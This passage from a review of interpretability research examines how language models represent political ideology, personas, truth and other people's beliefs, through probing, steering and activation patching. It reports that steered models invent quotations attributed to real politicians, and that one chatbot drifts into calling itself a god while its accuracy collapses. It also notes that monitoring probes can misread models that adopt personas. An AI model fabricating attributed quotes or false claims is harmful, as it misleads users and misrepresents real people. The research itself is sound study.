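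To test whether the directions affect what the models write, the researchers added them to the heads' activations while the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. They varied the strength from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative), because fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent beyond that range. GPT-4o rated the slant of the texts, and on a sample of 21 essays its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people, some from each party and some from neither.

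Steering strength correlated with conservative slant at 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The researchers did not test whether steering along random directions had a similar effect. But general damage to the text should be similar for positive and negative strengths, so it can't easily explain why positive strengths made the text more conservative and negative strengths made it more liberal.

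In Llama 2, steering worked in layers 1 to 21 (0.540) but not in layers 22 to 32 (−0.022), although one of the model's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26. This is another case in which a probe can read a property at a layer where changing it has little effect.

Steering also affected texts about two events after Llama 2's training data ended, with correlations of 0.479 and 0.470. One was a law to promote nuclear energy. The texts quoted at two steering strengths both supported the law, but the one steered left emphasised emissions and marginalised communities, while the one steered right emphasised dependence on Russia and China. Steering therefore changed the reasons as well as the verdicts, though the prompt's summary of the law had already mentioned Russia and China.

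The steered text doesn't always express a coherent viewpoint. In one statement about same-sex marriage, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

### A partisan direction learned from tweets

Tam (2026) argues in *The Amplifying Mirror* that roll-call scores contain no information about how partisans talk, which a language model has to reproduce. Tam instead used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by party, and the model Llama 3.1 8B.

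When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe on each layer's residual stream at the tweet's last token. The probes' AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, rose from about 0.53 in the earliest layer to more than 0.92 by layer 14 and 0.945 in the final layer.

Some of the probe's accuracy may come from recognising individual authors. Rand Paul, for instance, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and a probe trained on some of these tweets can classify the others without detecting any political content.

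Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained to act on the change. At that layer, the probe's AUC on tweets left out of training was 0.935, while the difference in means scored only 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. But Sadeghi and Becker found similar gaps for truthfulness and sentiment, and variation within each class can produce such a gap even if there is only one direction.

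Tam steered the model on 150 political prompts, using pushes of 15–30% of the activation's length, and describes three effects:

- The position can reverse. Steered left, the model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective", and steered right, as "a nightmare for taxpayers".
- The style can change while the position stays the same. The model opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions, but quoted a Democratic senator when steered left and medical associations when steered right.
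- The model can invent quotations and attribute them to real people with suitable politics, such as a Republican congressman's estimate of the tax increase under Medicare for All.

Tam illustrates these effects with examples rather than counts, and some don't fit the expected pattern. Support for adding seats to the Supreme Court came mainly from the left. Yet when steered left, the model attributed to Barack Obama the view that adding seats was a "grave threat" to democracy, and when steered right, it generated an argument that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. With the partisan direction removed, the same prompt produced an invented newspaper byline, so steering towards a party is not the only cause of invented sources.

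Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral either. The model then described Bernie Sanders plainly but criticised Medicare for All in a way that sounded conservative. Tam suggests that the model may lean to one side in ways that no single direction captures, that partisanship may have several dimensions, or that later layers may restore what the experiment removed.

Steering also affected some prompts without explicit political content. Asked where to move in the US, the model listed places such as Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

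Tam trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations to examine what the direction consists of. Five of the ten features that mattered most for predicting party at layer 18 responded to recognisable talking points. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and energy, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. Another of the ten responded to hostile language from both parties. So the partisan direction may combine many topics and styles of argument, including some that depend on who was in government when members wrote the tweets.

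The "mirror" in the title refers to Tam's claim that a model infers a user's politics and writes text to match, which would amplify the user's existing beliefs. The experiments support only part of this claim. They show that the model can detect partisanship in text and that its output changes when Tam shifts its activations along the same direction. A direct test would measure whether users' remarks also shift the activations along this direction, and whether removing that shift stops the model from tailoring its answers.

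### Four directions instead of one

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, object that a single axis mixes different disagreements. They give the example of France's National Front, which people usually place on the far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. They use four dimensions from 8values, an online political quiz:

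| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Markets |
| Diplomatic | Global outlook | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

GPT-4o wrote left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, each assigned to one dimension. The researchers computed directions for each dimension in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes were the most accurate of their three methods. At its best layers, each model's probes averaged 92–96% accuracy on new statements.

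Hu and colleagues' main evidence that political dimensions get mixed up comes from Llama 3 8B. In layer 8, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28, it had fallen to −0.17. They conclude that the model separates the concepts as it processes the text.

The 0.85 is weak evidence that the model itself confuses these concepts. It comes from the least accurate method, whose average accuracy was only 50–54% in four of the eight models, even at the best layers. This method takes the direction along which the differences between left- and right-leaning statements vary most. In an early layer, that direction might reflect something unrelated to politics, such as how GPT-4o phrased the statements.

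Their test on new kinds of statements is more informative. A probe trained on a single left–right axis did well on statements like those it was trained on, but its accuracy fell on statements from two online quizzes, while the probes for four separate dimensions remained accurate. But one of the quizzes, 8values, had also supplied the definitions for the training statements, which gives the latter probes an advantage they might not have on ordinary political writing.

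Steering the models along these directions also changed what they wrote. When asked about inherited wealth, Mistral-7B emphasised its harms if steered left on economics and defended it if steered right.

### One dimension or several?

These findings are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. If the direction for authority is the reverse of the one for liberty, the −0.17 in layer 28 means that left-wing economics and left-wing civil views have a cosine of 0.17. That is small, but about ten times what random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions would typically produce. If all pairs of the four left-wing directions had this cosine, their average would have a cosine of

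√((1 + 3 × 0.17)/4) ≈ 0.61

with each of them. A single left–right axis could then read and steer all four to some extent, while missing most of what distinguishes them.

Kim and colleagues showed that one axis is useful, but not that it is the only one. They trained their probes to predict a one-dimensional score, so they could find only one dimension. Two other studies also fixed the number of dimensions in advance. Hu and colleagues found four directions because they labelled four kinds of statement, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) scores models on two axes, economic and social, because its questionnaire does.

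Steering on other tasks gives some evidence that models represent political viewpoint in more than one dimension. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used Kim and colleagues' method to find directions in three models. Steering Llama 2 to the left made it label more statements as conservative, as though it were judging them from a position further left. In Llama 3.1, steering to the left usually had the opposite effect.

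Zhang also asked the models whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and asked the same about a conservative. Steering hardly changed the answers about the liberal. Steering Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to answer that the conservative would vote for Biden. Zhang concludes that models store political ideology in several partly separate structures.

A simpler explanation for the liberal's vote is that the prompt states the person's ideology, so a model that keeps its own slant separate from the facts about this person should still answer "Biden". The conservative's shift is harder to explain this way, and suggests that a direction found in politicians' statements doesn't mean the same thing in every task.

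Models may nevertheless tend to link views on the economy with views on government in what they write. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave seven models personas that combined a position on each. The models' answers came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian combinations than to the left-authoritarian and right-libertarian ones (p = 0.016).

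A stronger test would steer only economic views and measure whether social views change too. If social views changed about as much as economic ones, a single dimension would describe well how the model uses ideology. If they stayed the same, the directions that researchers label as separate would also work separately in the model.

### Does the probe read reputations?

Kim and colleagues' prompts contain little more than a politician's name. A probe could therefore be detecting facts the model learned about famous people, such as that Elizabeth Warren is a liberal Democrat, instead of the viewpoint of the text the model is about to generate. Testing the probe on politicians left out of its training doesn't rule this out, because the model's own training data covers them too.

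Nourji tested this by asking models to spell politicians' names backwards. Although the task is unrelated to politics, probes on the best attention heads still predicted the politicians' roll-call scores.

| Model | Statement by the politician | Name spelled backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.881 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.692 |

The name alone therefore accounts for much of the original result. The values in the last column are close to the 0.75 that a probe would reach by recognising only the person's party. Asking for a statement also contributes to the result, perhaps because the model then retrieves more information about the person.

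The results for news outlets only partly answer the objection, since the models have also learned the reputation of Fox News. Text without a named speaker provides better evidence. When Kim and colleagues had Mistral write a balanced essay on immigration, one probe gave liberal values for the passage on immigration's benefits and conservative values for the passage on its problems. They present this as an illustration and leave a systematic test to future work. Tam also applied probes to tweets without including the author's name, although a tweet may mention names and slogans that reveal the party.

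Steering is the strongest evidence that the directions store more than facts about individuals, because adding them changes an essay on abortion that mentions no politician, which such facts alone should not do. The directions appear to combine a politician's reputation with the kinds of argument associated with that reputation. This is enough to imitate a typical liberal or conservative, but it doesn't show that the model represents how a particular politician differs from the party.

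### Ordinary voters and other countries

An axis based on members of Congress may fit ordinary people poorly. Converse found in the 1950s that candidates for Congress had much more tightly connected opinions than the public. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds a weak connection between economic and social positions in people's political conversations with chatbots. The correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 across three collections of chats, so one position explains at most 13% of the variation in the other.

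Someone at −0.8 on economics and 0.8 on social issues would average 0 on a single scale, the same as a moderate at 0 on both. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that Americans' party identities and policy views increasingly line up along one axis. That alignment makes a single axis more useful for describing groups, but these two people would still get the same score.

The axis also works better in some countries than in others. Kim and colleagues applied the US probes in Llama 2 to 411 parties elsewhere and compared the results with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project. The correlation was 0.531 overall. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries. Country estimates based on only a few parties are uncertain, but English is widely spoken in all four of the countries with these high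 correlations.

A mismatch between US and foreign politics explains only part of the problem. Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004, so these probes did not depend on the US axis. The best heads reached only 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.458 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.667 in Llama 3.1. The time period does not explain the gap, because probes for US politicians from the same period reached 0.798 to 0.874. The models' training data may contain less about European politicians, especially in English.

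Nourji also found that the heads that best predicted US ideology tended to predict European ideology best too, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings of heads. The rankings for the name-spelling task were less similar to either (0.48 to 0.62). This suggests that the models process both kinds of politics in some of the same places. But the US and European prompts had nearly identical wording, which could account for part of the similarity, and the US and European probes could be using different directions in the same head. Applying a US probe to the European politicians would show whether the direction is shared.

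## What changes inside a model when it adopts a viewpoint?

Researchers steer a model towards one political party by adding a vector to its activations. A persona prompt such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" also changes the activations. One account is that the prompt adds a persona vector to an otherwise unchanged map of concepts. The other is that it rearranges the map, so that "liberal" lies closer to "good" for a liberal persona than for a conservative one.

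### How to tell the two accounts apart

Suppose that a persona adds the same vector p to every activation. The difference between "good" and "bad" is then

(good + p) − (bad + p) = good − bad,

so the semantic axis between them does not change, and neither does the cosine between any two axes.

In a two-dimensional example, "liberal" is at (1, 0), "conservative" at (−1, 0), "good" at (0, 1) and "bad" at (0, −1). The axis from "conservative" to "liberal" is (2, 0) and the axis from "bad" to "good" is (0, 2), so their cosine is 0. Adding (3, 3) to all four words leaves both axes unchanged. But if a liberal persona moves "liberal" to (1, 1) and "conservative" to (−1, −1), the first axis becomes (2, 2), and its cosine with the second rises to 0.71.

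| Measurement | Same vector added to everything | Rearranged map |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two axes | Stays the same | Can change |
| Score from a fixed linear probe | Shifts equally for all statements | Shifts by different amounts, or in opposite directions |

The accounts are compatible if they apply to different layers. A persona could start as a single vector in an early layer, and later layers could then process each word differently.

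### A one-sentence persona

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) compared four system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. One asked for a liberal Democrat's answers and another for a conservative Republican's. The other two, an empty prompt and "Respond as a helpful AI assistant", were baselines.

The researchers inserted each of 9,493 common English words into five short prompts, such as a question about what the word means to the model, and averaged the activations at the last token. They built 33 semantic axes separately under each system prompt. Their main results come from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

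With no system prompt, a word's position between "conservative" and "liberal" was almost uncorrelated with its position between "bad" and "good" (r = 0.02). The correlation rose to 0.21 with the assistant prompt and to 0.75 with the liberal persona, under which words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good". The conservative persona reversed this, so words closer to "conservative" tended to be closer to "good" (r = 0.79).

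An added vector could produce some of this correlation, because the researchers divide each word's position by the length of its activation, and the addition changes that length by a different amount for each word. The cosines between axes are better evidence because an added vector cancels out of them.

| Pair of meanings | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "Liberal" and "us" (as opposed to "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
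| "Liberal" and "good" | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| "Hard" and "conservative" | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| "Hard" and "good" | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| "Hard" and "strong" | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Under the liberal persona, "collective" also had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with "good" and 0.38 with "successful", while both were close to zero under the conservative persona. Gender associations changed less. "Feminine" had a similarity of 0.19 with "us" under the liberal persona, and "masculine" had a similarity of 0.18 with "strong" under the conservative persona.

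Most of the map was similar under both personas. "Lawyer" remained close to "attorney", and the average cosine differed by only about 0.10. Averaging activations over all tokens after the system prompt produced the same pattern of differences, but half as large. The effect is therefore strongest at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

### Other models and partisan text

For each of the 528 pairs of the 33 axes, Kozlowski and colleagues took the cosine between the two axes under the liberal persona and subtracted the cosine under the conservative one. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. About three quarters of the way through the layers, the differences in one model correlated with those in another at 0.84 on average.

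They then trained separate word embeddings on liberal and conservative text, using about 69 million tokens of each. The differences between these embeddings correlated with the differences between personas at 0.64 on average across the eight models. The researchers provisionally suggest that a persona prompt produces a space like the one a model would learn from that side's texts alone.

A small number of pairs may account for much of both correlations. The axis between "liberal" and "conservative" changed by far the most, and it appears in 32 of the 528 pairs. Suppose those 32 cosines changed by 0.5 each and the other 496 by 0.07, which gives roughly the observed average. The 32 pairs would then contribute about 77% of the total squared change (8.0 of 10.4). Two models could therefore agree well just because each persona favours its own side. The paper does not report correlations without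 that axis, which would show how far the agreement extends to the rest of the map.

### Steering under a persona

Kozlowski and colleagues next tested whether the changed cosines predict changes in spillover, the side effect of steering along one axis on judgements about another. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two opposite words it associated with a third word, while steering it along a different axis with a vector a third as long as the activation. They did this for 1,000 words and all 1,056 combinations of steering axis and judgement.

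The table shows how well the cosines from each persona predicted the spillovers.

| Source of the cosines | Spillovers under the liberal persona | Spillovers under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

A persona's own cosines predict its spillover best, but the opposite persona's cosines predict it fairly well too, as expected if the two maps are largely the same. The differences in cosine between the personas also predict the differences in spillover (r = 0.69, about 48% of the variation).

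This is good evidence that the rearrangement affects the model's answers. A stricter test would steer both personas along the same vector. If each persona is steered along its own version of the political axis, the liberal persona's version already points partly towards "good", so adding it might make judgements more favourable under any persona.

Another useful experiment would be to add a persona vector in an early layer, without a persona prompt, and measure the axes in later layers. If the same rearrangement appeared, a single added vector would be enough to cause it.

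### When the same claim changes sides

The researchers also trained probes for truth and morality with no system prompt, then applied them unchanged under both personas. The training data were uncontroversial. The true and false statements came from Wikipedia articles and covered facts such as a film's genre. The moral examples were pairs of actions, such as telling a supervisor honestly that one is ill or lying about it.

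They used three kinds of probe: one on the full activation, one on eight sparse autoencoder features, and one built from the model's representations of words such as "true" and "false". With no system prompt, the probes were 94–99% accurate on new uncontroversial truth claims and about 99% accurate on moral examples. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the accuracy of the sparse autoencoder probe for truth fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

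Contested claims gave very different results. For truth claims associated with liberals, the probe on the full activation gave a median probability of "true" of 86% with no system prompt and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, all three probes gave medians well below 50%. For actions associated with conservatives, such as some involving gun ownership, the probes gave median probabilities of "acceptable" of 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one.

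Switching from the liberal to the conservative persona lowered the scores for liberal truth claims and raised those for conservative ones. A single added vector can't explain this, because it would move every statement's score in the same direction.

However, the truth probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Both personas would give the same answer about a film's genre but different answers about election fraud, so a probe that detects answers would stay accurate on ordinary facts and shift on contested ones. The model's behaviour fits this explanation. It rarely denied climate change even under the conservative persona, and the probes still classified many conservative truth claims as untrue.

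A probe used to monitor a model may be accurate on ordinary statements but still give inconsistent readings once the model has adopted a persona.

### Roles that develop during a conversation

A model can also take on a viewpoint without an explicit persona prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B over the course of conversations. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, and measured how much further the correct answer lay along the direction than the wrong one.

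In one experiment, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two reversed answers. After that, wrong answers to other questions lay further along the factuality direction than correct ones. An ethics direction reversed in the same way. Both directions had apparently tracked which response was appropriate, which is normally the factual or ethical one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples when they trained the factuality probe for their later experiments, but its readings were still unstable. In one conversation, a chatbot makes increasingly grand claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe's readings had reversed for questions about chakras but not for general science questions. The model's answers changed in much the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on questions about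 chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

The readings also reversed in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, although what counts as a factual answer is less clear there. The researchers replayed both conversations from scripts that Gemma had not written, as though it had taken part. They got similar results when they talked with Gemma itself about consciousness.

Two further experiments suggest that the role matters more than the topic. In a scripted argument between two language models, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. They shifted much less after a science fiction story about a conscious language model, although the story covered similar ideas. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and they see no need to assume a deeper change in what it knows or believes.

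Steering in the same direction could also push the model towards "yes" in an empty context but towards "no" after the conversation about chakras. This reversal didn't happen after the conversation about consciousness. The study covers only a few conversations, and the readings hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The main experiments also measured factuality after the answer had been filled in, so they can't show that the changed representations caused the model's answers.

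### Context that should matter and context that shouldn't

A model's judgment of whether a sentence is true should sometimes depend on context. "In New York, days are shortest in December" is true on its own, but a model might reasonably treat it as false in a story where December falls in summer. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether truth probes respond logically to context.

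In one experiment, statements followed premises that supported or contradicted them. One probe in Llama 2 7B assigned supported statements an average probability of 0.78 when the text called the premise correct and 0.59 when it called the same premise incorrect. Although the probe had been trained on statements without premises, the direction it found reflected the surrounding text as well as what the model had learned beforehand.

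But the same probe responded to context that should have made no difference. A premise made of random letters changed the probe's output about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise had 90% of the real premise's effect. When the researchers trained the probe on statements with premises, irrelevant context still had more than half the effect of the real premise.

Moving a premise's activation towards "false" in Llama 2 13B lowered the probability of statements the premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of those it contradicted. The model therefore seems to use truth directions when it combines sentences, even though the readings along those directions are not always logical.

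A simple instruction can also change the direction a truth probe learns. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) put the question "Is the following correct?" before statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. For simple facts, the directions of probes trained with this question were nearly at right angles to those of probes trained without it.

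The angle between two probes is weak evidence on its own that the model's representation changed, because probes can point in different directions and still classify equally well. A better test is to train a probe on one prompt and test it on the other. For simple facts, this sharply reduced performance at some layers, so the question affected more than which of several good probes training found.

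The choice of layer matters too. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on positive statements about cities misclassified nearly all the negated ones, but in the middle layers it worked for both. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma report a related pattern in four models. The truth directions with and without context were roughly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones.

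Some apparent effects of context may come from reading the activations at too early a layer. This is unlikely to explain the effects of political personas, which were close to zero in early layers and appeared only 40–50% of the way through the models.

### The case for fixed directions

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that directions should stay the same across contexts. Parts of a transformer read the residual stream through fixed weights. Suppose one of these parts reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation h with a vector w. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, w·h must be the same in both, so the difference between the two activations must be at right angles to w.

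For a feature with a single fixed direction d, they write the activation in context c as

h(c) = α(c)d + η(c),

where η(c) contains everything at right angles to d. The context can change the strength α(c) but not the direction.

One test used the model's activation for a word such as "France" as a direction and checked whether it identified phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head chose the right one of five countries 83% of the time and the right one of six emotions 52% of the time. Both are well above chance, although selecting the best head after seeing the results inflates these figures.

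The argument depends on the assumption that the same weights can read the feature in every context, which the experiments with personas and conversations call into question. Saurez and colleagues also note that the argument may not apply to features that control which tokens the model attends to. But there is some evidence that directions carry over between contexts. *How Context Shapes Truth* cites earlier work in which probes trained on factual statements also worked on questions about a supplied passage.

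Fixed directions are compatible with much of what Kozlowski and colleagues found. In the two-dimensional example, the liberal persona moved "liberal" and "conservative" but not "good" or "bad", so a fixed probe for "good" would still work even though the political axis turned. Similarly, the morality probes remained accurate on ordinary actions under both personas, while contested actions moved from one side to the other. In the equation, the persona would change α(c) for the contested actions and leave d unchanged.

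A direct test of this would be to compare the axis from "bad" to "good" under the two personas. A cosine near 1 would mean the axis had stayed in place and other concepts had moved relative to it. Kozlowski and colleagues report cosines only between different axes under the same persona.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a truth direction might depend on context. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Telling the two apart helped the model predict the text, and a truth direction emerged. If larger models learn in a similar way, their truth directions may partly reflect the kind of source that produced the text. Partisan claims also tend to appear together, so a persona prompt could make one side's claims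 seem to fit the text better, though the experiment did not test this extension to politics.

### Partisan media and partisan people

The main evidence that the personas resemble real liberal and conservative viewpoints is their match with partisan text, but that text, which consists of news articles, political podcasts and campaign emails, comes mostly from professionals. The liberal news sources include HuffPost and NPR, and the conservative ones include Breitbart and Fox News. Each article is labelled liberal or conservative based on its outlet, regardless of its content.

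Most Democrats and Republicans do not write about politics for a living, and campaigns write emails to raise money and win votes. Commentators' opinions may also be more tightly connected than the public's, as Converse found for congressional candidates. A persona that matches partisan media could therefore be a stereotype of that media's readers. The models have probably also learned from many similar articles, so they would likely match partisan media even if few voters think this way.

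A correlation also doesn't measure how much the personas exaggerate the differences between the two sets of texts. If three cosines differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 between the texts and by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between the personas, the correlation is 1, although the differences between the personas are three times as large.

The contested statements have a similar weakness, because GPT-5-mini predicted which side would endorse each one. The researchers treat these predictions as hypotheses. The probe results show that the personas differ in the direction another language model predicted, but they don't show that actual liberals and conservatives would disagree in the same way.

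The strongest result may be partly due to the wording of the persona prompts. The prompts contain the words "liberal Democrat" and "conservative Republican", so the model may simply associate the label it has been given with "good" and "us". Testing personas described by their views on taxes, abortion and immigration, without naming a party or ideology, would show how much of the change depends on the label.

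Comparing the personas with people would require human ratings. A survey like Kozlowski and Boutyline's, but with separate averages for Democrats and Republicans, would show which associations differ between the parties and by how much. The spread of ratings within each party would also show how many of its voters share the associations found in their party's persona.

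## Can a model keep different people's views apart?

A persona prompt gives a model one viewpoint for a whole conversation, but ordinary text often contains several. An account of a quarrel between neighbours has two versions of events, and the model must connect each version with the right neighbour. Some models can do this for feelings, as in the stories about Carl, who hates parties, and Jack, who loves them. Claude also has separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's. Beliefs are harder because they can be false, so the model has to store both what someone believes and what is true, and keep the two separate.

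### What a false-belief story requires

Psychologists have long used false-belief stories to test whether children can do this. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used one about a barista called Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor does not see this happen. To answer questions about the story, a model needs to store or work out:

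- what the pitcher contains now (almond milk)
- which events Noor saw (the filling but not the swap)
- what Noor believes the pitcher contains (oat milk)
- what the coworker believes it contains (almond milk)
- which belief belongs to which person and which object.

The list grows quickly. With three people and four objects, it can include 12 beliefs and four facts, not counting beliefs about other people's beliefs.

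Correct answers don't prove that a model keeps track of all this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. It also describes an objection by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who changed a familiar task in which a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" misleads a person who reads the label. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person would know what was inside. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best models match people on many such tests but still fail after simple changes. A model could pass the original tests by recognising a common type of story, so researchers have also looked at activations.

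### Probes for two perspectives

Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement about the object. Each story had one version in which the character saw the change and one in which she didn't. The researchers trained two linear probes on each attention head, one for whether the character believed the statement and one for whether it was true.

| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True for Noor | True in fact |
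|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | It contains oat milk | Yes | No |

Many attention heads carried information about what was actually true. Most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

If a head stored only whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement matched reality, as two separate directions, no weighted sum of those two facts could classify more than three of the table's four rows correctly, or 75%. The 80% exceeds this limit, though only modestly, so the better heads seem to combine the two facts into something closer to Noor's belief.

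Zhu and colleagues treat the second perspective as the model's own, hence the word "self" in their title. But their labels mark only what is true in the story. A model could represent that a dragon in a fairy tale is asleep without representing any opinion of its own about dragons.

They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes while Mistral answered questions about the characters' beliefs. The table shows how often its answers were right.

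| Steering direction | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character but false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered with the truth, regardless of what the character had seen. Steering it along the direction from a probe for all four combinations of the two labels doubled its accuracy on false beliefs. This also helped on two related tasks, one of which was predicting what the character would do next.

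However, this direction pushes the model towards treating the character's belief as false even when it is true, which probably explains the lower accuracy in the first column. The last column is therefore the best measure of whether the model keeps the two perspectives apart. The figure there rose substantially in Mistral. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, it rose only from 37% to 38%, although accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%.

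### How a model looks up a belief

These experiments don't show how the model finds the right belief when someone asks about it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in Llama 3 70B, using very short stories. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer in the first sentence, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee in the second.

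The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. For Bob's belief, it should answer "unknown", because nothing in the story indicates that he saw Carla fill the cup.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink an *ordering ID*, a pattern in the activations that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. Instead of looking for the names directly, the model uses these IDs to find information, in a process the researchers call a lookback. It places one copy of an ID next to the information it may need later and another where a question arises. Attention then matches the two copies and retrieves the information.

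For the question about Carla's cup, the steps are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the words for characters and objects carry their ordering IDs.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" carries the IDs of Carla and the cup along with its own. This binds the character, the object and the drink together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their IDs also reach the last token of the prompt, by about layer 34.
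4. A first lookback matches these IDs with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". The last token carries this ID, and not yet the word itself, in layers 34 to 52.
5. A second lookback, between layers 52 and 56, uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

### Testing the account by patching

The most striking evidence concerns step 4. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. If that activation contained the answer, the model should say "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories.

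Patching in layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The "beer" result is hard to explain unless the model first retrieves a position and then the word.

To test the binding in step 2, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences. They copied the activation at "beer" from the reversed story to "beer" in the original, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed the same, so only the information about position should have changed. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model's answer switched from "coffee" to "beer", as the account predicts.

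Another experiment added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob should know what is in the cup. The researchers patched activations from a story in which he can see Carla into one in which he can't. Patching the sentence about what he sees changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink only in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. This fits a lookback between layers 24 and 31, because both copies of the ID have to match.

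### How general is the lookup?

Prakash and colleagues found the same process in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. They chose models that were already good at the task, and analysed only stories where the models answered correctly. Other models did much worse. Gemma 3 27B was right 53% of the time when the stories had no sentences about who could see whom, and 39% of the time when they did. The prompts also included instructions on how to track beliefs and when to answer "unknown".

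The main stories contain no false beliefs, since Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The researchers therefore repeated some of the tests on the kind of stories that Zhu and colleagues used. The lookbacks appeared in similar layers but in different directions in the activations, so a direction found in one set of stories might not work in the other. When stories had three characters, none of the three models could consistently work out what each character knew from sentences about who could see whom.

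If this account is right, the model finds Bob's beliefs by his place in the story, and there is no "Bob direction" that contains them. If the story had introduced Carla first, she would have the ID that Bob has here.

### Belief and reality in the same format

A model also has to distinguish questions about someone's belief from questions about reality. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for small groups of directions that controlled the answer in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

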